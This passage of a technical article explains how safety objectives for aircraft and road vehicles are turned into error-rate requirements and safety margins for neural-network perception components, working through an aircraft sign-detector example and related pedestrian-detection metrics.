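# Relating neural network training and test data to safety margins in safety-critical systems

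## What has to be shown before a learned component may carry a safety function?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as aircraft brakes, car steering or railway signalling. Before it enters service, its makers have to show that dangerous failures will be rare enough. For some years engineers have been trying to hand part of the work in such systems to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters tuned on many examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Networks recognise objects in camera images far better than hand-written rules do, but they also make mistakes on inputs that nobody can list in advance. A designer who uses one has to state how much error the rest of the system can tolerate and then show, mostly from data, that the network stays below that amount. The safety margin is the difference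 between the error the system can tolerate and the error the designers permit or measure.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A neural network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft comes close to a restricted part of the airport. The full system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning function.

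### Hazards, severity and safety objectives

Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to the parts. They first identify hazards (called failure conditions in aviation), which are conditions of the whole system that could lead to an accident. In the braking system, one hazard is that the warning stops working without the crew knowing, and another is that the warning malfunctions. Either could end with the aircraft on a taxiway it must not enter or on a road that crosses its path.

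Each hazard then gets a severity grade based on its worst credible outcome. Both of these hazards count as minor because pilots watch for signs themselves while taxiing, and the warning only backs them up if they are distracted. Without pilots, the same missed sign would get a higher grade, even if the network and its data were unchanged.

The severity of a hazard determines its safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability of the hazard, averaged over flights and usually stated per flight hour. For large aircraft, each step up in severity lowers that probability by a factor of one hundred.

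| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Usual development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

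Pai gives the figure for minor hazards. The stricter ones come from the guidance to CS 25.1309, the European rule for systems on large aeroplanes, and from its American counterpart. An event at the minor limit would occur about once in six weeks of continuous flying, and one at the catastrophic limit about once in 114,000 years. These figures are all averages, so a system can meet its objective over a year of flights and still have a far higher failure rate on the few evenings when a low sun shines into the camera.

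Engineers draw a fault tree to connect a hazard to the parts of the system. The hazard is at the top, and the events that could cause it branch out below, joined by an "or" where any one of them is enough and an "and" where several must occur together. Small probabilities roughly add under an "or", and they multiply under an "and" if the events are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warning fails if the camera fails, the computer fails or the network misses a sign. If the limit for the warning is 10⁻³ failures per hour, a designer might allow 10⁻⁴ each for the camera and the computer, which leaves 8 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs. Engineers work down the tree in this way to divide an objective among the parts, and work up it to check that a finished design meets the objective.

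The probabilities that the network and the pilot each miss a sign can be multiplied to get the probability that both miss it only if the two failures are independent. They may not be, because glare that hides a sign from the camera may also hide it from the pilot.

### Why software gets a level of rigour

A limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour is easy to interpret for a pump or a relay, because parts wear out and the maker can run thousands of them and count the failures. Software does not wear out, but any faults in its code are present at delivery and give the same wrong result whenever the same inputs and internal state recur. Running the program until it fails is infeasible for the strictest limits, where one failure is expected every billion hours.

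Aviation's software guidelines, chiefly DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), therefore deliberately avoid failure probabilities, as Pai notes. They use a development assurance level, a letter grade based on the severity of the hazard. The more severe the hazard, the more rigour developers must apply. In a reply to comments on a 2016 proposal, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process.

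Rigour here means that the developers write down the requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, test against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests execute. If the requirements are right and the code does exactly what they state, the software has no errors, so there is no error rate to estimate. Real projects only approach this ideal, but an auditor can check each step.

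With a neural network, the first step, specifying the requirement, already fails because nobody can define in pixels what a "No Entry" sign looks like at every distance and in every light. Examples have to replace the definition. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. The study adds that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting this assumption.

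The later links are no stronger. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, observe that engineers cannot interpret a network's individual parameters, which limits any tracing from requirement to implementation. Measuring coverage does not help either. Every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage.

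This problem is less severe when a network replaces an existing algorithm, because engineers can compare the two sets of answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in which a compact network replaces a computation-heavy algorithm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins agreed on a way to show compliance at level D, with no relaxation of the usual rigour. No such algorithm exists for recognising signs in photographs, which is the more typical case, since people mostly use networks where they can't write a good rule.

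A team can thus follow every step of its process, make no mistakes, and still end up with a network that is wrong on one picture in five hundred. The National Academies committee states that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that system designers must take this into account. Rigorous development is still worthwhile because it catches mislabelled pictures and faulty conversion software, but it does not establish how often the finished network errs, so someone must also quantify the error rate. Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical safety objective for a learned component.

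### The network, the component and the data

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, and returns an output, such as "sign" or "no sign". Training sets its parameters, which then stay fixed unless the network continues to learn in service. Neither EASA nor the FAA is ready to approve networks that keep learning for safety-related use on aircraft.

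The learned component consists of the network and the software around it. In the braking system, software ahead of the network converts the video signal into pictures of the kind that the developers used in training. Software behind it counts detections over a short run of pictures and confirms a sign once the count reaches a threshold. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation by the two bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, calls this combination a "machine learning constituent" and treats it as "a single entity for assurance purposes". A network that misses the sign in one picture in ten may be part of a component that hardly ever misses a sign, because the component gets several chances to detect each one. With a very strict threshold, the component can miss signs more often than the network does in single pictures.

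Every claim about a component holds only within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, such as light, weather, speed and distance. For example, the ODD for a sign detector might include dusk and wet runways but exclude snow. Pai treats a careful account of how often the various inputs occur within the ODD as a key requirement, in addition to defining its boundary.

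Developers divide their examples into separate sets. They use the training data to adjust the network's parameters, and the validation data to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. (In systems engineering, "validation" has a different meaning, which is checking that a system is fit for its purpose.) They use the test data only at the end, to measure the finished network. The sets must be independent. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the test measures how well the network remembers its training data.

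### How a fixed network can have a failure probability

Probability seems out of place at first. Given the same picture, a fixed network returns the same answer every time, right or wrong, and no dice roll anywhere inside it. The chance comes from outside, from which pictures the aircraft happens to meet. Pai defines the probability of failure accordingly:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

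Here *X* is the set of all possible inputs, Pr(*x*) is the frequency with which input *x* occurs in use, and **1**<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) is 1 if the network *f* gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total frequency of the inputs that the network gets wrong, which is the share of wrong answers over a very long run of inputs drawn at those frequencies. If inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

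Suppose the pictures fall into three condition classes. Clear daylight supplies 90 per cent of them, and the network errs on 1 in 1,000. Dry dusk supplies 9 per cent, with an error on 1 in 100. A wet runway at dusk supplies the last 1 per cent, with an error on 1 in 5. The contributions are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.002, which add up to a failure probability of 0.0038, or about one picture in 260. The wet runway at dusk accounts for more than half of that total, although it supplies only 1 per cent of the pictures. A test set that left it out would give an estimate less than half the true value.

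If the aircraft moves to a rainier airport, where wet dusk makes up 10 per cent of the pictures and clear daylight 81 per cent, the failure probability rises to about 0.022, nearly six times as high, even though the network is unchanged. A failure probability depends on the conditions of use as well as the network, so it means very little when quoted without those conditions.

This quantity differs from a safety objective in two ways. It counts every wrong answer equally, although a miss on one distant picture may do no harm if the next picture corrects it. It is also a rate per input, while the objective is a rate per hour or per flight, so converting one to the other requires a separate derivation. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because nobody knows the right answer for every possible picture or the exact frequency of each. Engineers can instead estimate it from test data or bound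 it with a stated confidence.

Some people in aviation are uneasy with this language. According to the SAE International and EUROCAE slides, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the network meets its specified error rate, which is a much weaker claim than developers of ordinary software aim to make.

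### The rules as of December 2026

The general rules for learned components in civil aviation are still in draft. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA explains that the proposal would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September the agency had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular branches of aviation. According to EASA's own summary of the data provisions, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and make sure that training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions of use.

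A concept paper accompanies the proposal and offers non-binding guidance. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue covers further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and systems that operate with no human user present. The previous issue, from 2024, already contained detailed objectives for data. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says it expects assurance to include evidence, clearly linked to the safety assessment, that the system performs its function safely within its declared domain, as well as controls on how developers collect, select and label their data.

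The technical standard meant to supply the method, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is behind schedule. In August 2025 the working group was aiming for June 2026 and still working through some 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to assurance level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B. This generally keeps networks out of functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, so the objectives for learned components in the near future will be around 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, far less strict than 10⁻⁹.

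The FAA has instead assessed each application case by case, leaving general standards for later. It also thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the resulting network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties for which the FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence, including expected error, level of confidence and completeness of the data. Similarly, *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, calls for clearly defined performance targets for AI components, demonstrated with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

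For road vehicles, the main documents have already been published. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when the camera works and the code runs as written but the car fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically addresses AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is provisional and ranks below a full international standard. The draft ISO circulated includes a clause on "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments". Learned components already steer driverless taxis, where a missed detection can kill, but ISO 21448 has no equivalent of aviation's fixed scale. Manufacturers must choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

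## What is a safety margin when the component is a neural network?

Structural engineers usually state a safety margin as a factor of safety, which is the load at which a part fails divided by the largest load expected in service. For most of an airliner's structure, the required factor is 1.5. If the largest load expected on a wing fitting is 100 kilonewtons, the fitting must carry 150. The extra strength allows for weak batches of metal, rough calculations and gusts stronger than expected.

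The method works because engineers can find the failure load, by calculation or by pulling a sample until it breaks, and because loads can be ranked from light to heavy. Metal fatigue aside, a fitting that holds 150 kilonewtons will hold 100, so one test at a heavy load covers all lighter loads.

Pictures cannot be ranked by difficulty the way loads can be ranked by size. A network that finds a sign in fog may miss the same sign in sunshine because the shadow of a lamp post falls across it. Passing a hard test picture therefore does not show that the network will pass all the easier ones, and there is no known equivalent of the load at which a structure fails. Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that results from a test set are difficult to extrapolate to the whole operational domain, partly because the set may contain few critical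 situations. They added deliberately awkward examples to the test sets of a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector, and both components scored worse.

A learned component can still have a safety margin, but engineers measure it in four ways, each with its own unit.

### Four margins and their units

| Margin | What it compares | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Distance or time available, and distance or time needed | Metres or seconds |
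| Error rate | Tolerated error rate, and the stricter required error rate | Errors per image or per encounter |
| Input perturbation | Change an input can undergo before the output changes, and change expected in use | Depends on the change, such as levels of brightness |
| Statistical | Error rate measured in a test, and the upper bound which that test supports | Errors per image or per encounter, at a stated confidence level |

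For the aircraft's sign detector, Pai derives a tolerated miss rate of about 0.124 per image from the safety objective and sets the required rate at 0.1. The error-rate margin is therefore 0.024, or 24 misses per thousand images that contain a sign. Dividing the two rates gives 1.24, which looks like a factor of safety but doesn't measure how hard an image can get before the network fails.

A perturbation is a small change to an input that doesn't change the correct answer, such as added noise or a shift in brightness. How large a perturbation a network can withstand depends on the kind of change. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examined a network that Airbus is developing for taxiing and found it considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, a difference that a single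 overall robustness figure would not have shown.

A perturbation margin also applies to only one picture. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that every picture within a certain distance of a test picture gets the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. The proof also provides no evidence about wet runways at dusk if no test picture showed one. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, consider such local evidence insufficient alone to justify a claim about the safety of a whole system. Pai suggests, as future work, dividing one tolerated error rate between failures caused by perturbed or abnormal inputs and ordinary mistakes on unseen pictures.

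The statistical margin exists because a test covers only a sample of pictures. Suppose a detector misses 80 signs in 1,000 independent pictures. The measured rate is 0.08, but another sample from the same runways would give a slightly different figure, so the tester can claim only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.096. The statistical margin is the difference, 0.016 misses per picture. With 8 misses in 100 pictures, the measured rate is the same but the bound rises to about 0.14, which is above the tolerated rate. A wide statistical margin, unlike a wide physical one, is undesirable because it means that the tester knows too little about the true rate. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty on the assessor's part from the randomness in which inputs occur in service.

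### The "margin" of a classifier

In machine learning, "margin" instead means the distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. Developers often use the difference between the network's scores as the margin. If a network gives "sign" a score of 0.98 and "no sign" 0.02, the margin is 0.96.

A large score margin means that the score is far from the decision boundary, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, a network that gives a real sign a score of 0.01 has a large margin on the wrong side of the boundary. A score of 0.98 can be read as a 98 per cent probability that a sign is present only if someone has checked that, in the conditions of use, about 98 per cent of pictures with that score contain one.

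Distance from the boundary is closely related to the perturbation margin. If developers measure it in input pixels, it is the smallest change that flips the answer. It becomes a safety margin only when they compare it with the changes expected in the camera's images in service. Some training methods, however, enlarge a distance measured inside the network, after several layers, and a long distance there can correspond to a very small change in the picture. When a supplier says a network has a large margin, a safety engineer therefore needs to ask what units the margin was measured in.

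### How much room the aircraft has

In the braking system, the physical margin is the distance left over after the pilot has reacted and the aircraft has stopped. Pai takes the figures from an earlier assessment of the system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and does not repeat their derivation. Ordinary mechanics is enough for a reconstruction:

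$$\text{margin} = d - v\,t - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *d* is the distance at which the component can first detect the sign, *v* the speed of the aircraft, *t* the pilot's reaction time and *a* the deceleration. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second. At that speed it rolls 46.3 m during the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react and another 19.8 m while braking at 6 m/s², a total of 66.1 m. The greatest distance from which Pai requires detection is 85 m. That leaves 18.9 m, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds.

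The component has to decide within these 1.2 seconds, and Pai gives it 12 images to do so. The rate inferred from these figures is ten images a second, so the aircraft moves about 1.5 m between images.

If the decision takes all 12 images, there is practically no reserve. The aircraft rolls 18.5 of the 18.9 m while the images are taken, so it stops less than half a metre short of the sign. This calculation leaves out the time needed to process the images, sound the alert and build up brake pressure. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation framework for testing how well roadside sensors help cars avoid pedestrians and cyclists, allows 25 milliseconds for communication and processing alone. In that time the aircraft would roll another 39 cm, about the whole remaining distance.

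The component confirms a sign after six detections. If a sign is easily visible and the component detects it in each of the first six images, the warning comes after 0.6 seconds, with more than 9 m to spare. This reserve shrinks as signs become harder to detect, and disappears for the difficult ones.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If a wet surface halved the maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², the aircraft would need 86 m to stop, so a sign detected at 85 m would be too close. If the deceleration stayed at 6 m/s² but the pilot took 4 seconds to react instead of 3, only 3.4 m would remain, enough for two images. Slowing to 20 knots would let the aircraft stop within 40 m and give the component 4.4 seconds, or more than 40 images, to decide. To gain as much time at 30 knots, the network would have to detect signs from 134 m away.

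*LSM* (2024) makes the same comparison for cars in a safety metric for lane detection. A component gets the full range score of 1.00 if it detects lane markings further ahead than the distance the car needs to brake or change lanes. Otherwise, the score depends on the speed of a possible impact. The full score does not show the size of the margin, because a car with half a metre to spare gets the same 1.00 as one with fifty metres.

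### Why equal miss rates can mean unequal safety

Suppose engineers test two sign detectors on 100 pictures taken at evenly spaced distances from 0 to 85 m. About 22 of the pictures show a sign more than 66 m away, far enough for a warning to come in time at full taxiing speed. Each detector misses ten signs, so both have the miss rate of 0.1 that Pai requires. The first detector's misses are all beyond 66 m, so it fails on about 45 per cent of the pictures that matter for a timely warning. The second misses only nearer signs, so it fails on none of those pictures.

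The pictures that matter are also the hardest, because the sign is smallest in them. Between 85 and 66 m, its area in the image grows by about two thirds. A single miss rate for the whole approach averages over this change. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a way to avoid this averaging for a camera system at city crossings. Its developers measured recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, as a continuous function of the object's area in the image. They used that curve in simulations to set how often each road user went undetected.

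Missing a pedestrian is more dangerous when the car is close. If the detector misses someone 60 m ahead in one image, it can find them in the next with plenty of road left, but at 10 m the next image may be too late. Ordinary recall counts both misses equally. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a detector that finds two vehicles out of four, which has a recall of 0.5 whichever two it finds. The paper proposes ranking objects by their risk of collision and measuring recall separately for each rank.

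*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) similarly classed pedestrians in nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, as critical if they were less than 20 m away and a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds, roughly the braking time from 30 miles per hour. The earliest possible collision was the first moment at which the area the car could reach overlapped the area the pedestrian could reach. Only 159 of some 7,600 pedestrians, about 2.1 per cent, were critical.

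They trained two common detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, with three versions of the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a pedestrian to whom the network gives a score *p*, the penalty is

$$-\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma-\kappa}\,\log p$$

where α is a constant and γ controls how far training discounts people whom the network already detects well. In the safety-adapted version, κ rises from 0 for a harmless pedestrian to 1 for the most critical. At a score of 0.6 and a γ of 2, raising κ from 0 to 1 makes the penalty two and a half times as large. The other two versions leave κ out. Average precision, in the table below, is a standard overall score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are real. The numbers of missed pedestrians follow from the recall.

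| Detector and loss | Average precision, all pedestrians | Recall, critical pedestrians | Critical pedestrians missed, of 159 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, γ = 2 | 0.441 | 0.881 | 19 |
| RetinaNet, γ = 1 | 0.429 | 0.899 | 16 |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 0.440 | 0.906 | 15 |
| FCOS, γ = 2 | 0.476 | 0.918 | 13 |
| FCOS, γ = 1 | 0.457 | 0.830 | 27 |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 0.474 | 0.950 | 8 |

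FCOS with γ = 1 has a higher average precision than any version of RetinaNet, but it also misses more critical pedestrians than any of them. A team that relied on the overall score could therefore choose the more dangerous detector. Critical pedestrians have little effect on an overall score because there are so few of them. If the first RetinaNet had found all 19 critical pedestrians it missed, its recall over all pedestrians would have risen by only a quarter of a percentage point.

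The gains from the safety-adapted loss are less certain, because they amount to only four or five people out of 159, which could be chance. The misses are also counted in single images, and the detector may find the same pedestrian in a later image. The best detector for critical pedestrians, the safety-adapted FCOS, has a precision of 0.322, so about two of every three detections are false. Lyssenko and colleagues could not work out how many of these false detections would matter, because calculating the risk requires the true position of a real pedestrian. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which compares 44 trained networks, puts avoiding missed pedestrians first, but warns that precision strongly affects how an automated car operates in complex surroundings.

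*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives a detector a single safety score between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). It multiplies the criticality of each missed object by the likely severity of a collision with it, then counts the worst miss sixteen times and the second worst four times. In one simulated scene, the detector misses a car that approaches from the left and will collide with the test vehicle. Over 28 frames, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other vehicles.

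A score like this helps engineers find dangerous scenes and compare detectors, but it has no unit. Nobody can convert the difference between 0.74 and 0.04 into metres or misses per thousand encounters, and weights other than sixteen and four would give different scores. Measures based on time to collision have a unit, but someone has to choose the threshold below which an object counts as critical. Gamerdinger and colleagues found thresholds between 1 and 4 seconds in the literature, which correspond to 13 to 53 m at 30 miles per hour. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that measures based on distance have the advantage of supplying the threshold directly. For instance, an object is critical if it is closer than the braking distance.

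*CarlaNCAP* counts whole encounters and reports the share in which the simulated car avoids a collision. The car avoids a collision only if the detector finds the person in at least three consecutive frames, early enough for braking at 7.72 m/s² to prevent the impact. A detection that comes too late counts as a failure, even if the detector finds the person in every later frame.

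## How does a system's safety objective become an error rate for the network?

Counting the encounters in which a car avoids a collision is a good way to judge a component that already exists. Before a component is built, its designers have to work backward from the highest acceptable probability that an encounter goes wrong to the number of single images the network may misjudge. Pai does this for the aircraft braking system, and most of the calculation needs only a fault tree and one formula.

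### From the hazard to the learned component

The hazard is a malfunction of the warning, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The warning malfunctions if it sounds with no restricted area nearby or stays silent when the aircraft approaches one. Pai adapts the assessment from Dmitriev and colleagues, who treated a missing alert as a loss of the warning function. Pai corrects this, because an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is working.

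Several events below the hazard can cause it. The cockpit system that displays the alert may malfunction, other hardware may fail, or the braking controller may send the wrong signal. A wrong answer from the learned component can cause a wrong signal.

The whole warning is allowed a malfunction probability of 4 × 10⁻³ per flight, based on an average flight of four hours. Pai keeps the tenth of this that Dmitriev and colleagues allotted to the component, which is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai then halves that figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because the aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs on an average flight and the component can miss either of them. Pai gives the unit as per flight or per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs produces a limit per encounter. At this limit, an aircraft that passed six signs on every flight would reach three times the component's allowed probability per flight,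 even if the network were unchanged.

### Is a failure probability for software a category mistake?

The learned component is the only software in this fault tree with a failure probability. Recommended practice in aviation allows only hardware failures as the lowest entries, and Pai follows it for the ordinary code in the controller and the warning system. A traditional safety engineer can object that a failure probability doesn't apply to the network either, because software faults are design errors and the remedy is careful development. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the same principle in ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics.

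Pai replies that the randomness comes from the inputs, and that fault trees can handle this kind of probability as easily as a hardware failure rate. This reply is sound, though it would also apply to ordinary software, whose faults appear only on some inputs. In practice, programmers remove the faults that testers find in ordinary code, so no known errors remain, but a network still misses some signs after the best training available. Leaving the network out of the fault tree would therefore mean assuming that it misses none.

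Development rigour also achieves less for a network such as a sign detector, which has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable model. Salay and Czarnecki worked out how many of the methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a complete specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, nearly all the testing methods remain but only a quarter of the verification methods.

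The objection is still partly valid, however. A relay's failure rate depends on a few conditions, such as temperature and vibration, that engineers can reproduce in a laboratory, but far more conditions affect a picture of a sign.

### Six detections out of twelve

Engineers call the component's rule for confirming a sign a K-of-n rule, here with K = 6 detections, in any order, out of n = 12 images. The component fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image has the same probability *p* of a miss, and the images are independent of one another, the probability of failure follows from the binomial distribution:

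$$P(\text{no confirmation}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *i* misses. The first factor is the number of ways *i* misses can fall among twelve images, which is 792 for seven misses. With *p* = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add another 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The component therefore fails in about 5 encounters in 100,000, a quarter of the objective.

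The failure probability reaches the objective of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124, so this is the highest tolerable miss rate. Pai sets the required rate at 0.1, so the network must achieve a recall of at least 0.9 in testing. In machine learning terms, 0.124 is the highest acceptable generalisation error, the expected share of wrong answers on unseen inputs.

Raising the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.124 makes the component four times as likely to fail, because seven misses have to coincide for it to fail. At a miss rate of 0.2, it would fail in about 4 encounters in 1,000, 78 times as often as at 0.1.

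### Missed signs and false alarms

The tolerated miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the rule requires. The table below applies the same formula to other thresholds, with the objective still at 2 in 10,000. The last column gives the probability that the component confirms a sign when there is none. It uses an invented rate of 1 false detection per 20 empty images and again treats images as independent.

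| Detections needed, of 12 | Tolerated miss rate per image | Probability of a false confirmation in 12 empty images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 0.083 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 12 | 0.00002 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |

Accepting a single detection would minimize missed signs. Even a network that missed the sign in almost half of all images would then catch enough signs, but the crew would constantly get false alarms.

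Even with six detections, false alarms could be the larger problem, because an aircraft spends far more time away from signs than near them. Fifteen minutes of taxiing at ten images a second produce 750 separate runs of twelve images. At the invented rate, the crew would get a false alarm on about 8 flights in 1,000, which is 20 times the component's whole allowance per flight.

Pai's fault tree includes false confirmations, but the derivation covers only encounters with a real sign and assigns the entire allowance to misses. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. If half the allowance went to false alarms, the tolerated miss rate would fall from 0.124 to 0.111, and the required rate of 0.1 would still be strict enough. A more serious gap is that no requirement limits the network's false detections.

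False alarms on the road can kill. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, treats "ghost braking" (braking for a pedestrian who is not there) as a high-severity hazard that the driver has almost no chance of counteracting. A designer of such a system cannot make up for a network that misses too many people by lowering the detection threshold, because that would cause more ghost braking.

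Pai also assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no objects that could be mistaken for the sign. The required error rate does not yet allow for disturbed images. A network that met this rate on clean images could exceed it if the lens were dirty.

Dmitriev and colleagues had set a much higher limit for the same system, 0.19 misses per image. According to Pai, they required five detections instead of six and used the Poisson distribution, an approximation that works best when each event is rare, though they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. For their figures, the binomial gives a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, which happens to equal the component's allowance before Pai halves it. With the halved objective, their rule would allow a miss rate of about 0.17. The two teams' limits, 0.19 and 0.1, differ mainly because of their choices about the threshold, the number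 of signs per flight and the reserve.

### When the images fail together

The binomial formula requires the twelve images to be independent trials. But the camera takes them a tenth of a second apart, and they show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. If the paint has faded in the first image, it has also faded in the last. Pai accepts that the images are correlated and violate this requirement.

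In the extreme case, the network either succeeds on all twelve images of an encounter or fails on all of them. The component then has one chance instead of twelve, so with a miss rate of 0.1 it fails in one encounter out of ten, which is 500 times the objective.

Real encounters probably fall between this case and full independence, but a little correlation is enough to make the component miss the objective. Suppose the sun is low in one encounter out of twenty, and the network then misses half the images. In all other encounters it misses 7.9 per cent, so the average miss rate is still 10 per cent. Even if the images within each encounter are independent, the component now fails in about 1 encounter in 50, nearly a hundred times the rate the objective allows, and almost all of the failures happen in low sun.

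The failure probability rises when the miss rate varies between encounters, because a bad encounter has a high miss rate in all its images. Variation within a single encounter does not raise it. If the miss rate is 0.15 for the six most distant images and 0.05 for the six nearest, the failure probability drops from 5 to about 3 in 100,000.

A very rare condition can by itself use up the failure rate that the safety objective allows. If the network never recognises one unusual make of sign, and the aircraft meets that make once in 5,000 encounters, the component fails in 2 of every 10,000 encounters because of these signs alone. They add only 0.0002 to the miss rate per image, which is far too little to stand out in a test.

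Pai replies that the independence assumption serves only to specify the requirements. Engineers must verify the finished component by testing it on correlated images like those in service, not by using the binomial model. Pai adds that random errors lie between the best case, where the component is always right, and the worst, where it is always wrong. Pai therefore concludes that a component verified against the requirements will also meet the objective.

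This is enough if engineers test the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter in Pai's list by running whole encounters and counting how often the component fails to confirm the sign, because the result then includes the effect of correlation. But if they only check single images against the list's limit of 0.1 misses per image, a component that misses the sign in either every image of an encounter or none of them can pass and still fail one encounter in ten.

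The per-image limit is also not strictly necessary. A network that always missed the sign in the five most distant images and always found it in the other seven would have a miss rate of 0.42, but the component would still confirm every sign.

The required rate of 0.1 is therefore a useful training target but weak evidence of safety. Verifying the network by encounter requires much more test data, because twelve images of one sign count as a single trial, and Pai's estimate of the test data needed is for independent single images.

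Test data can at least show how badly the assumption fails. If images were independent at a miss rate of 0.1, 28 per cent of encounters would have no misses and about 11 per cent would have three or more. A test with many perfect encounters and a few with eight or nine misses would show that errors cluster. Pai also limits the share of misses in each run of twelve images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses exceed this limit, so a component that exactly met the required rate would break it by chance in about one encounter in nine. This makes the limit more useful as a sign of clustering than as a requirement.

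### Contracts for road vehicles

Researchers working on automated driving have approached the same problem through contracts between the parts of a system. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, define a trained model by the assumptions under which it has to work and the guarantees it must then fulfil. In the notation used so far, their performance claim is roughly

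$$P\big(G(x, f(x)) \mid A(x)\big) > r$$

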